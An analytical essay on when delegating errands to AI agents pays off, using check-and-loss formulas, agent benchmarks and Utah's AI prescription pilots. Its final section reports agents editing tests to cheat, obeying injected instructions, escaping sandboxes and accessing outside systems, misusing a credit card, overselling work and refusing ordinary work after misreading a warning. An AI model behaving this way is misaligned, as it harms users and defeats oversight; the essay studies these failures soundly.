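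Another example is a payment run, in which the owner of a small firm pays all the month's suppliers at once. The completed run is worth £100 to the owner, and doing it personally takes £70 worth of time. An uncaught error sends £5,000 to the wrong account. With a £10 check that catches 80% of errors, delegating loses £322.50 on average. The table shows how the result changes when one number changes.

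| Task | p | d | L | c | Delegating | Doing it oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner, no check | 62.5% | 0% | £30 | £0 | £1.25 | £5 |
| Dinner, phone call | 62.5% | 80% | £30 | £2 | £8.25 | £5 |
| Payments, quick look | 62.5% | 80% | £5,000 | £10 | −£322.50 | £30 |
| Payments, better model | 90% | 80% | £5,000 | £10 | −£20 | £30 |
| Payments, better check | 62.5% | 99% | £5,000 | £10 | £33.75 | £30 |
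| Payments, smaller loss | 62.5% | 80% | £200 | £10 | £37.50 | £30 |

A model that succeeds 90% of the time would still lose the firm money. The existing model becomes worth using if a program catches 99% of errors by comparing every payment with an approved invoice and the supplier's known bank details. A bank limit that keeps the worst loss to £200 works slightly better, provided the firm's payments fit under the limit.

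One more percentage point on d is worth more than one more on p when

(d − p)L > V

For the payment run checked with a quick look, the left side is £875 and the right side is £100, so the owner should improve the check first. For the dinner checked with a phone call, the left side is £5.25 and the right side is £20, so a better model would help more.

The formula counts a caught error as worth nothing, although the user can then do the job herself. Including that work would add £1.50 to the dinner with a phone call and between £2 and £12 to each version of the payment run, which doesn't change their order. ShellBench's strict grading also fails some attempts that would do little harm, so 62.5% probably makes delegation look worse than it is. People are poor at predicting whether a model will succeed at a particular task. This is another reason to work on d and L, since a user can often control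 both.

### When trying again helps

Running an agent three times without a way to check the plans doesn't improve the chance of choosing a correct one, because the user has no reason to prefer any of the three. With a perfect check, GPT-6 Astra's success rate in ShellBench would rise from 62.5% to 75.1%, which is its pass@3, the share of tasks it solves at least once in three runs.

Most everyday checks are imperfect. Suppose a user keeps rerunning the agent until a result passes a check that never rejects good work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted result is right is

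p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

With p at 62.5% and d at 80%, this is 89%. But the chance of an uncaught error also rises, from 7.5% with a single attempt to 10.7%, because each new attempt could contain a mistake that the check misses. Retrying raises the value of delegating the dinner from £8.25 to about £11.80. For the payment run, it increases the average loss from £322.50 to about £461.

Retrying is riskier because attempts at the same task aren't really independent. If a model always gets a certain task wrong, rerunning it until a result passes an imperfect check will eventually get a wrong result accepted. Two or three rejections in a row are therefore a good reason to give the task to a person.

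When a model's mistakes vary, agreement between attempts can be a rough check. It fails when the model repeats the same mistake, as many models did with the car wash. Repeating the whole task is also risky when an agent takes actions. For example, a second payment run would pay the suppliers twice. It is safer to repeat only the planning and then carry out the chosen plan once.

### A checker inside the agent

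An agent can also check its own plans before a person sees them. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel-planning system that divides the work among several agents, each running on a language model. One searches for flights, hotels and restaurants. A second, the Constraint Manager, lists the conditions the plan must meet, including those the user stated, those that appear only in the search results (such as a hotel's minimum stay) and unstated ones (such as returning to the home city at the end of a holiday). A third writes a plan.

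A Checker then compares the plan with every condition on the list. If the plan is valid, the work is finished. If it is invalid, the planner gets a list of the violations and tries again. If the Checker concludes that no plan can work with the options found so far, another agent suggests what else to search for. In one example, no accommodation in the chosen cities both offered a private room and accepted children under 10, so this agent suggested looking in a different city.

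On the TravelPlanner benchmark, ATLAS produced acceptable plans for 44.4% of requests, compared with 23.3% for the best alternative system. With live web search and users who changed their requests, ATLAS reached 84%, compared with 59% for an agent that alternated between reasoning and looking things up, and 27% for a single agent without this structure.

Longer lists of conditions had barely helped models in *WorldTravel*, so the gain in ATLAS probably came more from checking and revising plans than from listing the conditions. But the Checker can only enforce conditions on the list. If the Constraint Manager doesn't list the need for the car to be at the car wash, the Checker will approve a plan to walk there.

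If the 84% rate applied to the dinner booking, delegating it without a further check would be worth £12, which is more than using the weaker agent with a phone call. At the same rate, an unchecked payment run would lose £716.

### Errors that give no signal

Some errors are hard to catch because every action the agent takes succeeds. For example, a robot might slice raw chicken on a board, cook the chicken, then chop salad on the same unwashed board. The salad is now unsafe, and washing the board afterwards won't fix it.

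*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested six models for errors of this kind in a simulated kitchen with 77 possible actions and 262 objects. The models wrote complete plans for 100 recipes, which needed about 27 actions on average. A program carried out each plan and tracked details such as which surfaces had touched raw meat. It recorded immediate failures, where an action was impossible, and latent failures, where the plan continued but the result was spoiled or dangerous.

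The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 17 of its 100 plans without errors. GPT-5.4 wrote 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 11. Depending on the model, 29 to 56 plans contained a latent failure, and 20 to 45 contained one that no later action could undo.

These figures understate the models' cooking ability. The most common immediate failures came from losing track of the robot's physical limits. The robot can hold only one object at a time, so picking up an egg while holding a bowl counts as an error. The latent failures matter more because they include contaminated food and stoves left on.

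Lu and colleagues then told the models to predict the effects of each action before writing it down, look for hazards, and revise the action if necessary. This reduced latent failures per plan by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's error-free plans rose from 13 to 54. Weaker models gained less, and Llama 3.3 70B still made at least one error in every plan. Prompts have had mixed success with unstated conditions, but here a program judged the results and penalised both kinds of failure.

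By contrast, when GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and saw the result of each action in the kitchen, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback covered blocked actions but not contamination, and the extra actions the model took while correcting itself created more chances to contaminate something.

A payment to the wrong account resembles the unwashed board. The bank accepts it, the agent receives a confirmation, and the money may be gone before anyone notices. A check that only tests whether each step went through has a d close to zero for such errors. Predicting consequences wouldn't be enough for the payment run either, since even with the improved prompt, 14 of GPT-5.4's 100 plans contained an irreversible failure.

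### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A user who doesn't know p can begin with strict checks and loosen them as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health. Since October 2026, the system has been able to issue new acne prescriptions to adults, who answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The example is useful whatever kind of model the system runs on.

The company's plan, as quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), has three stages.

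| Patients | Check by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different schedule, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* matches the company's account.

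To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time, cause no serious harm, and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks certain patients, such as those who are pregnant, or sends them to a physician. The state must also approve in writing. If a severe adverse event occurs, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

The pilot raises d and also limits L. The system can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it can't treat minors or severe acne. Patients can consult a physician for free at any time.

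### When a good record justifies looser checks

A clean record on 100 patients shows less than it might seem to. If a system causes serious harm in a share r of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is

(1 − r)ⁿ

For 100 cases, the chance of seeing no serious harm stays above 5% until r reaches about 3%, so 100 cases without serious harm are still compatible with a rate of one patient in 34. Five hundred such cases lower the limit to about 0.6%, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000. A hundred cases may be enough for acne cream, which is unlikely to cause serious harm, but not for a drug that can kill.

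Agreement rates are uncertain too. A system that agrees with physicians in 95 of 100 cases could have a true rate between about 89% and 98%. A physician who sees the AI's suggestion first may also be inclined to accept it, so agreement doesn't prove that the AI is right. In Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. Comparing the AI's agreement rate with the rate among clinicians is better than using a fixed percentage, because physicians often have more than one reasonable choice.

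The record must also come from the same kind of task the agent will do next. Doctronic's original agreement allowed looser checks after any 250 renewals, so a good record on common, simple drugs could have led to looser checks on rarer and riskier ones. The state changed the rule to require 250 renewals for each group of medications. Separate records would suit errands too, because failures cluster in particular tasks, and 50 dinner bookings are very little evidence that an agent can handle payments.

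Some harm takes too long to appear in early records. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. They wrote that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". Each renewal could look correct to a reviewer who compares it only with the last prescription. The state continued the pilot and met with the board about its concerns.

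Looser checks also prevent less harm. In the first stage of the acne pilot, physicians can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. In the second, they can only limit how long the harm lasts. In the third, a 10% sample catches at most one error in ten unless a patient reports a problem. The sample can still show that the system has got worse, but slowly. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the system issued 500 a month, the 50 sampled would include at least one error in about 40% of months.

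A sensible schedule therefore raises the standard as the checks loosen. For example, Utah's agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medication, requires the AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews beforehand, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards.

### Google DeepMind's proposal

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out general rules for delegating to AI agents, including when one agent delegates to another. The paper does not test them in an experiment, but the cases above give some idea of where they would work.

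"Intelligent AI Delegation" lists 11 characteristics of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. Two of them, verifiability and reversibility, correspond closely to d and L. The paper's main safety rule, "contract-first decomposition", is that nobody delegates a task until there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too hard to verify, the delegator splits the task into smaller parts until each one can be checked.

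This describes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem very well, since Lean checked each intermediate theorem separately and a proof is correct if every theorem in it is. It describes travel and cooking less well. A hotel booking and a museum booking can each be correct and still overlap, and a meal can be unsafe even if every step succeeded, so everyday plans need to be checked as a whole as well as part by part.

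Unstated conditions are also a problem for any contract. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests instead of carrying them out automatically. That would help when a model detects a problem but continues anyway, but a model that has overlooked the car has no reason to ask about it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting the value of each transaction and requiring oversight for agents with little track record. They also propose that agents get explicit confirmation before doing anything irreversible. These rules on authority would have helped Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop. A spending limit would have reduced the losses on tungsten cubes. The researchers also warn that many agents can fail together when they rely on a few underlying models, which fits the shop's experience with a manager that ran on the same model as Claudius.

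Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to earn more freedom through a good reputation, and they recognise that an agent could build one by accepting only easy tasks. Utah closed a similar loophole when it began counting each group of medications separately. In the simulated shops, an agent that lies to suppliers and withholds refunds can also build an excellent record if that record contains only profits. Tomašev and colleagues suggest also scoring how an agent works, which would require someone to read its messages.

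They also warn about people taking the blame for decisions they don't control. Every prescription in the Utah pilot carries a physician's licence, but in the third stage no physician will look at most of them. The company, Nolla, shares the responsibility because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids it from disclaiming liability for harm from the system's outputs.

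Checking takes time, so Tomašev and colleagues would exempt short, predictable tasks with little at stake from the full procedure. The dinner booking probably qualifies, because drawing up a contract and verifying it would cost more than the £15 of time it saves. For financial transactions, they want checks that nobody can skip for speed.

Too many checks can also lower d, because people who have to confirm every small step get used to approving without looking. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest asking for human attention mainly when a task is critical or the system is uncertain. Uncertainty is the weaker trigger, because agents are often confident about work that has failed. In the payment run, safer triggers would be facts that a program can read, such as a new bank account, an unusually large amount or a payment the bank can't reverse. The owner would then see a few payments each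 month and have time to ring the supplier about each one.

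## Whether weak spots predict misaligned behaviour

An agent that forgets to arrange a school pickup has made an honest mistake. An agent that tells the parent a neighbour will collect the child, when it never asked one, has misbehaved. If honest mistakes and misconduct tend to occur on the same tasks, users could treat a list of a model's weak spots as a list of places to watch for misconduct. Three hypotheses give different answers:

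- **Weakness:** misconduct gathers where competence is low, because a model that is out of its depth skips safeguards or makes things up.
- **Pursuit:** misconduct gathers where competence is high and the model pursues its goal hard, because getting around a rule takes skill and persistence.
- **Incentives:** misconduct occurs wherever training or instructions reward it or fail to discourage it, whatever the model's competence.

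More than one could be true, for different kinds of misconduct.

### Safety failures on everyday errands

ShellBench allows a first test of the weakness hypothesis because it has separate requirements for correctness (the work is right) and safety (the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step). Koc and colleagues found that 8,340 of 53,100 attempts failed at least one safety requirement. The rate was 9.9% among attempts that met every correctness requirement (2,589 of 26,151) and 21.3% among those that did not (5,751 of 26,948).

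The grading creates part of this difference. Many safety requirements are for the agent to do something, so leaving it out counts as a safety failure. Of the ten safety requirements that agents missed most often in the tasks chosen for public release, six can be failed by omission. For example, a plan fails one of them if it never mentions the school pickup. An agent that does half the work can therefore fail on both counts without doing anything harmful.

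The 711 attempts that left no files failed every requirement, but they explain little of the gap. Without them, the rate among incorrect attempts would still be at least 19.2%. Partly finished work may explain much more, but Koc and colleagues don't report results that exclude omissions. A single mistake can also break both kinds of requirement. In a task about freight charges, 40.3% of attempts failed on safety by recommending a duplicate or incorrect payment, which is also a wrong answer.

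A better test looks only at correct attempts and asks whether stronger models had fewer safety failures.

| Model | Attempts passed | Safety failures, all attempts | Safety failures, correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 24.4% | 20.7% |
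| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 20.6% | 7.9% |

Across the 12 models in ShellBench, stronger models had fewer safety failures over all attempts. The correlation between pass rate and safety failure rate is about −0.7, but this is partly automatic, because an attempt must meet the safety requirements to pass. Among correct attempts, the correlation is about −0.4. Excluding DeepSeek V4 Pro weakens it to about −0.1, which is close to no relationship.

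Only about a fifth of GPT-6 Luna's attempts met every correctness requirement, compared with about two thirds of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Luna's correct attempts were presumably on easier tasks, which may have offered fewer chances to do harm, so its 7.9% doesn't show that it is more careful than Carbon.

The safety verdicts are also noisy. When people regraded a sample, they agreed with 81 of the automatic judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. The requirements also record only outcomes, so an agent could fail one through carelessness rather than misalignment, for example by sending client details to Meera Iyer instead of Meera Shah. ShellBench therefore offers some evidence that less competent agents are more careless, but very little evidence about misconduct.

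### Scoring harm separately

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 44 office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage. Twenty tasks measure ability, and the other 24 measure safety on a scale from −1 to 1. An irreversible harmful act, such as sending confidential figures outside the company, earns a negative score. Doing nothing earns 0, so the benchmark doesn't count omissions as harm. A program compares the accounts before and after each attempt.

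All the models in this table used the same harness, with instructions for each service and a list of safety rules.

| Model | Ability tasks completed | Safety tasks with a harmful act | Safety tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
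| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

The strongest and weakest models did harm equally often. GPT-5.4 did harm least often, partly because it refused to work in 39 attempts after misreading a technical warning as an order to stop. These estimates are rough because there were only 24 safety tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 8% to 40%, and no difference between two models was statistically reliable after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate link between weakness and harm.

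Without the instructions and rules, the models completed at most 8% of the ability tasks and did harm in at most 4% of the safety tasks. They were safe only because they couldn't use the services. The weakness hypothesis therefore can't hold at the lowest levels of ability, since an agent needs some competence to do damage.

Comparing tasks instead of models gives the hypothesis more support. Success was 23 percentage points lower, and harmful acts were 10.4 points more common, on tasks that involved several services than on those with one. Li and colleagues caution that they may simply have designed the multi-service tasks to be more complex.

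The models also did harm in different ways. A weak model may be easier to fool, while a stronger one can overreach or find a clever reason to ignore a warning. In one harness, Flash-Lite obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a document up to 90% of the time, while the two Claude models never did. But Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent email filters when asked for a one-time cleanup. Sonnet 4.6 read a legal notice against amending contracts, treated it as one of the planted instructions its safety rules had warned about, and changed all five contracts.

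### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Running the same task many times can provide a clue to why a model fails. A model that pursues the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, while a confused one should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much individual results scatter around that average. The incoherence of the errors is the share that comes from variance:

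incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are random.

Suppose two agents each fail 30% of their attempts at ten errands. One always fails the same three errands and never fails the other seven. Its results never vary, so its incoherence is 0. The other fails every errand three times out of ten. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, its average result on each errand is 0.7, which gives

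- bias² = (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09
- variance = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- error = 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30
- incoherence = 0.21 / 0.30 = 70%

The same formula gives GPT-6 Astra an incoherence of about 23% on ShellBench. Its three attempts had mixed results on 26.3% of tasks, and in a mixed set, two of the three pairs of attempts disagree. The variance is half the chance that two attempts disagree, or ½ × 0.263 × ⅔ ≈ 0.088, and the error is 0.375. More than three quarters of the error is therefore systematic. Systematic error is not a sign of a hidden goal, because an agent that overlooks the same file every time also fails consistently.

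Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Their firmest finding is that the longer a model reasons or acts, the more incoherent its errors become. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, split at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but clearly more incoherent when wrong.

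Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose slightly. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

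Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. If so, a model's weak spots on long, difficult tasks would predict accidents better than they predict misalignment.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent, even though it rarely errs and could be extremely dangerous. The post also argues that incoherence stayed the same or fell in most of the experiments on model size. Its last objection, which the ShellBench figure illustrates well, is that bias from lack of ability is different from bias from a tendency to do the wrong thing.

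One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The researchers later revised the paper and its summary, which now describes the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. The finding about length held up better against the criticism, but its cause is uncertain. On many questions, a long argument can plausibly reach more of the possible answers than a short one can, so the effect may come from the questions rather than the models.

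When each result is either right or wrong, a model's incoherence on a single task, by this measure, equals its success rate. An agent that improves from 70% to 90% on an errand therefore counts as more incoherent, even if the cause of its failures stays the same.

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear goals, so their results provide little evidence about models that learn a goal their developers specified badly. They warn that errors from badly specified goals could come to dominate as models get better at everything else. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

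### Cheating on impossible programming tasks

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, test this kind of behaviour with programming tasks from two existing benchmarks. They altered the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the right answer to a calculation is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell the agent not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if it finds one that is wrong. Any attempt that passes must therefore have broken the instructions.

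GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered answer when they came from large software projects, but only 2.9% when they were built from short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests. When a test required one error code to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 made the error code count as equal to any text.

Two results contradict the weakness hypothesis. Stronger models generally cheated more, and models cheated more often on tasks that had been easier before the researchers made them impossible. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a lot of code even to find a shortcut on a difficult task.

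ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheating, so an agent that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that never tries. The results show that being more capable helps a model cheat successfully, but not that more capable models are more inclined to cheat. Among Claude models, the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect than these differences in competence. On the short problems with contradictory tests, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt told models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so cheating under that prompt partly reflects a conflict in the request. But on the large projects, which already used the strict prompt, letting GPT-5 report a faulty task and stop cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. The same option cut o3's rate from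 49% to 12%, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

Because GPT-5 was equally competent with and without that option, the result supports the incentive hypothesis. It also suggests that letting an agent return an errand with a message such as "nobody is free to collect the child" would be a simple safeguard, since the agent would have less incentive to invent a neighbour who could do it.

### Skilled models that explained away the evidence

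In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. The models were highly skilled and persistent, working for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Later tests changed its view. New copies of Claude Mythos 5 that were shown single pieces of evidence from the exercise were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the task. Making the evidence somewhat clearer in the middle of the task barely changed the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

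Anthropic identified two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

This resembles one of the everyday weak spots, where Claude Opus 5 accepted impossible engineering designs that it rejected when asked only whether they were feasible. The two mistakes could plausibly share a cause, but nobody has tested whether models that make one are more likely to make the other.

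The incidents fit the pursuit hypothesis, since skilled models did serious harm by pursuing a goal too hard. But capability doesn't predict which models do this. Anthropic built simulated tasks with no permitted solution and counted how often each model did something severely harmful. In separate tasks, it counted attempts to leave the sandbox, the closed environment an agent is supposed to stay in.

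| Model | Severely harmful act | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of these models, yet it did severe harm far less often than Mythos 5 and never tried to leave the sandbox. The percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct, and in every case of severe harm the model had correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

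Differences in training explain the results better. Anthropic trains models partly on deliberately impossible tasks, and rewards them only if they accept failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. The final training also penalized unnecessary questions, which could discourage an agent running errands from asking about missing conditions.

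To test the effect of the omitted training, Anthropic resumed training from a midway version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is better evidence than a comparison of different models, because the two versions shared their earlier training.

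Another experiment changed the incentives in the opposite direction. Anthropic gave agents a simulated task that they could complete only by attacking an outside company. None of the eight regular models attacked, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Training isn't normally this extreme, but the result shows that rewards can cause serious misconduct in a model that otherwise doesn't display it.

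Similar lessons can enter training by accident. Some of Mythos 5's practice tasks on simulated websites were faulty and could not be solved as intended. The model sometimes responded by guessing passwords or making up data, and excused this on the grounds that the site wasn't real. In one episode, it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Such behaviour occurred in about 0.025% of its training episodes.

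However, Anthropic found no single root cause. Milder biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models. If training had consistently rewarded this reasoning, it should have become more common during training, but it didn't. Anthropic is also assessing its own models, and the evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

In the simulated shops, the most profitable model never lied, which is another reason to doubt that competence itself causes misconduct. Of the three hypotheses, incentives have the strongest support so far, because models behaved differently when researchers changed their instructions or training.

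Weak spots and misconduct could still occur together because everyday plans are hard to check, which makes it difficult for developers to train models to plan well and to penalise false claims about the plans. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that oversell their work and invent excuses for stopping early. The author says that using models for non-trivial tasks probably makes this more common or more visible. This is one person's experience, but we would expect it if poor checking let both honest mistakes and dishonest reports persist.

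### A study that could decide

A decisive study would vary competence, pressure and training separately, and would count lies separately from honest failures. One task could be the school pickup, with one version where a neighbour is free and another where nobody is. In the second version, the only honest reply is to tell the parent that nobody is available. Saying that a neighbour has agreed would count as a lie, while forgetting the pickup would count as an honest failure. Making up a neighbour's agreement takes almost no skill, so weak models could do it as easily as strong ones, which avoids the main problem with ImpossibleBench.

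Researchers would measure competence by how often the model solves the solvable version of the task. They could vary competence within one model by hiding the neighbours' replies among five files or among 200. To vary the pressure, they would tell some agents that only a covered pickup counts, and allow others to report that they had failed. To test the effect of training, they would need two versions of the same model, one that had practised accepting failure and one that hadn't.

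A standard statistical model could then estimate the chance m of misconduct:

log[m / (1 − m)] = a + b·C + g·P + h·(C × P) + k·T

C is competence, P is 1 under high pressure and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 for the version with the extra training. The weakness hypothesis predicts that b is negative, meaning misconduct falls as competence rises. The pursuit hypothesis predicts that h is positive, meaning pressure causes more misconduct in more competent models. If incentives matter regardless of competence, g should be positive and k negative, with b and h close to zero.

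Distinguishing a misconduct rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 independent attempts in each group. Failures cluster in particular tasks, so the study would need many different errands, not just many attempts at one. To check whether a false report came from a misreading, researchers could show the neighbours' messages to a new copy of the model and ask whether anyone had agreed. If the copy answered correctly, the original agent had probably not just misread the messages.

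The training comparison is the hardest part for outsiders to arrange, because developers rarely release two versions of a model that differ only in this way. Anthropic already has a nearly suitable pair, the released Mythos 5 and the version it trained on more of the impossible tasks.
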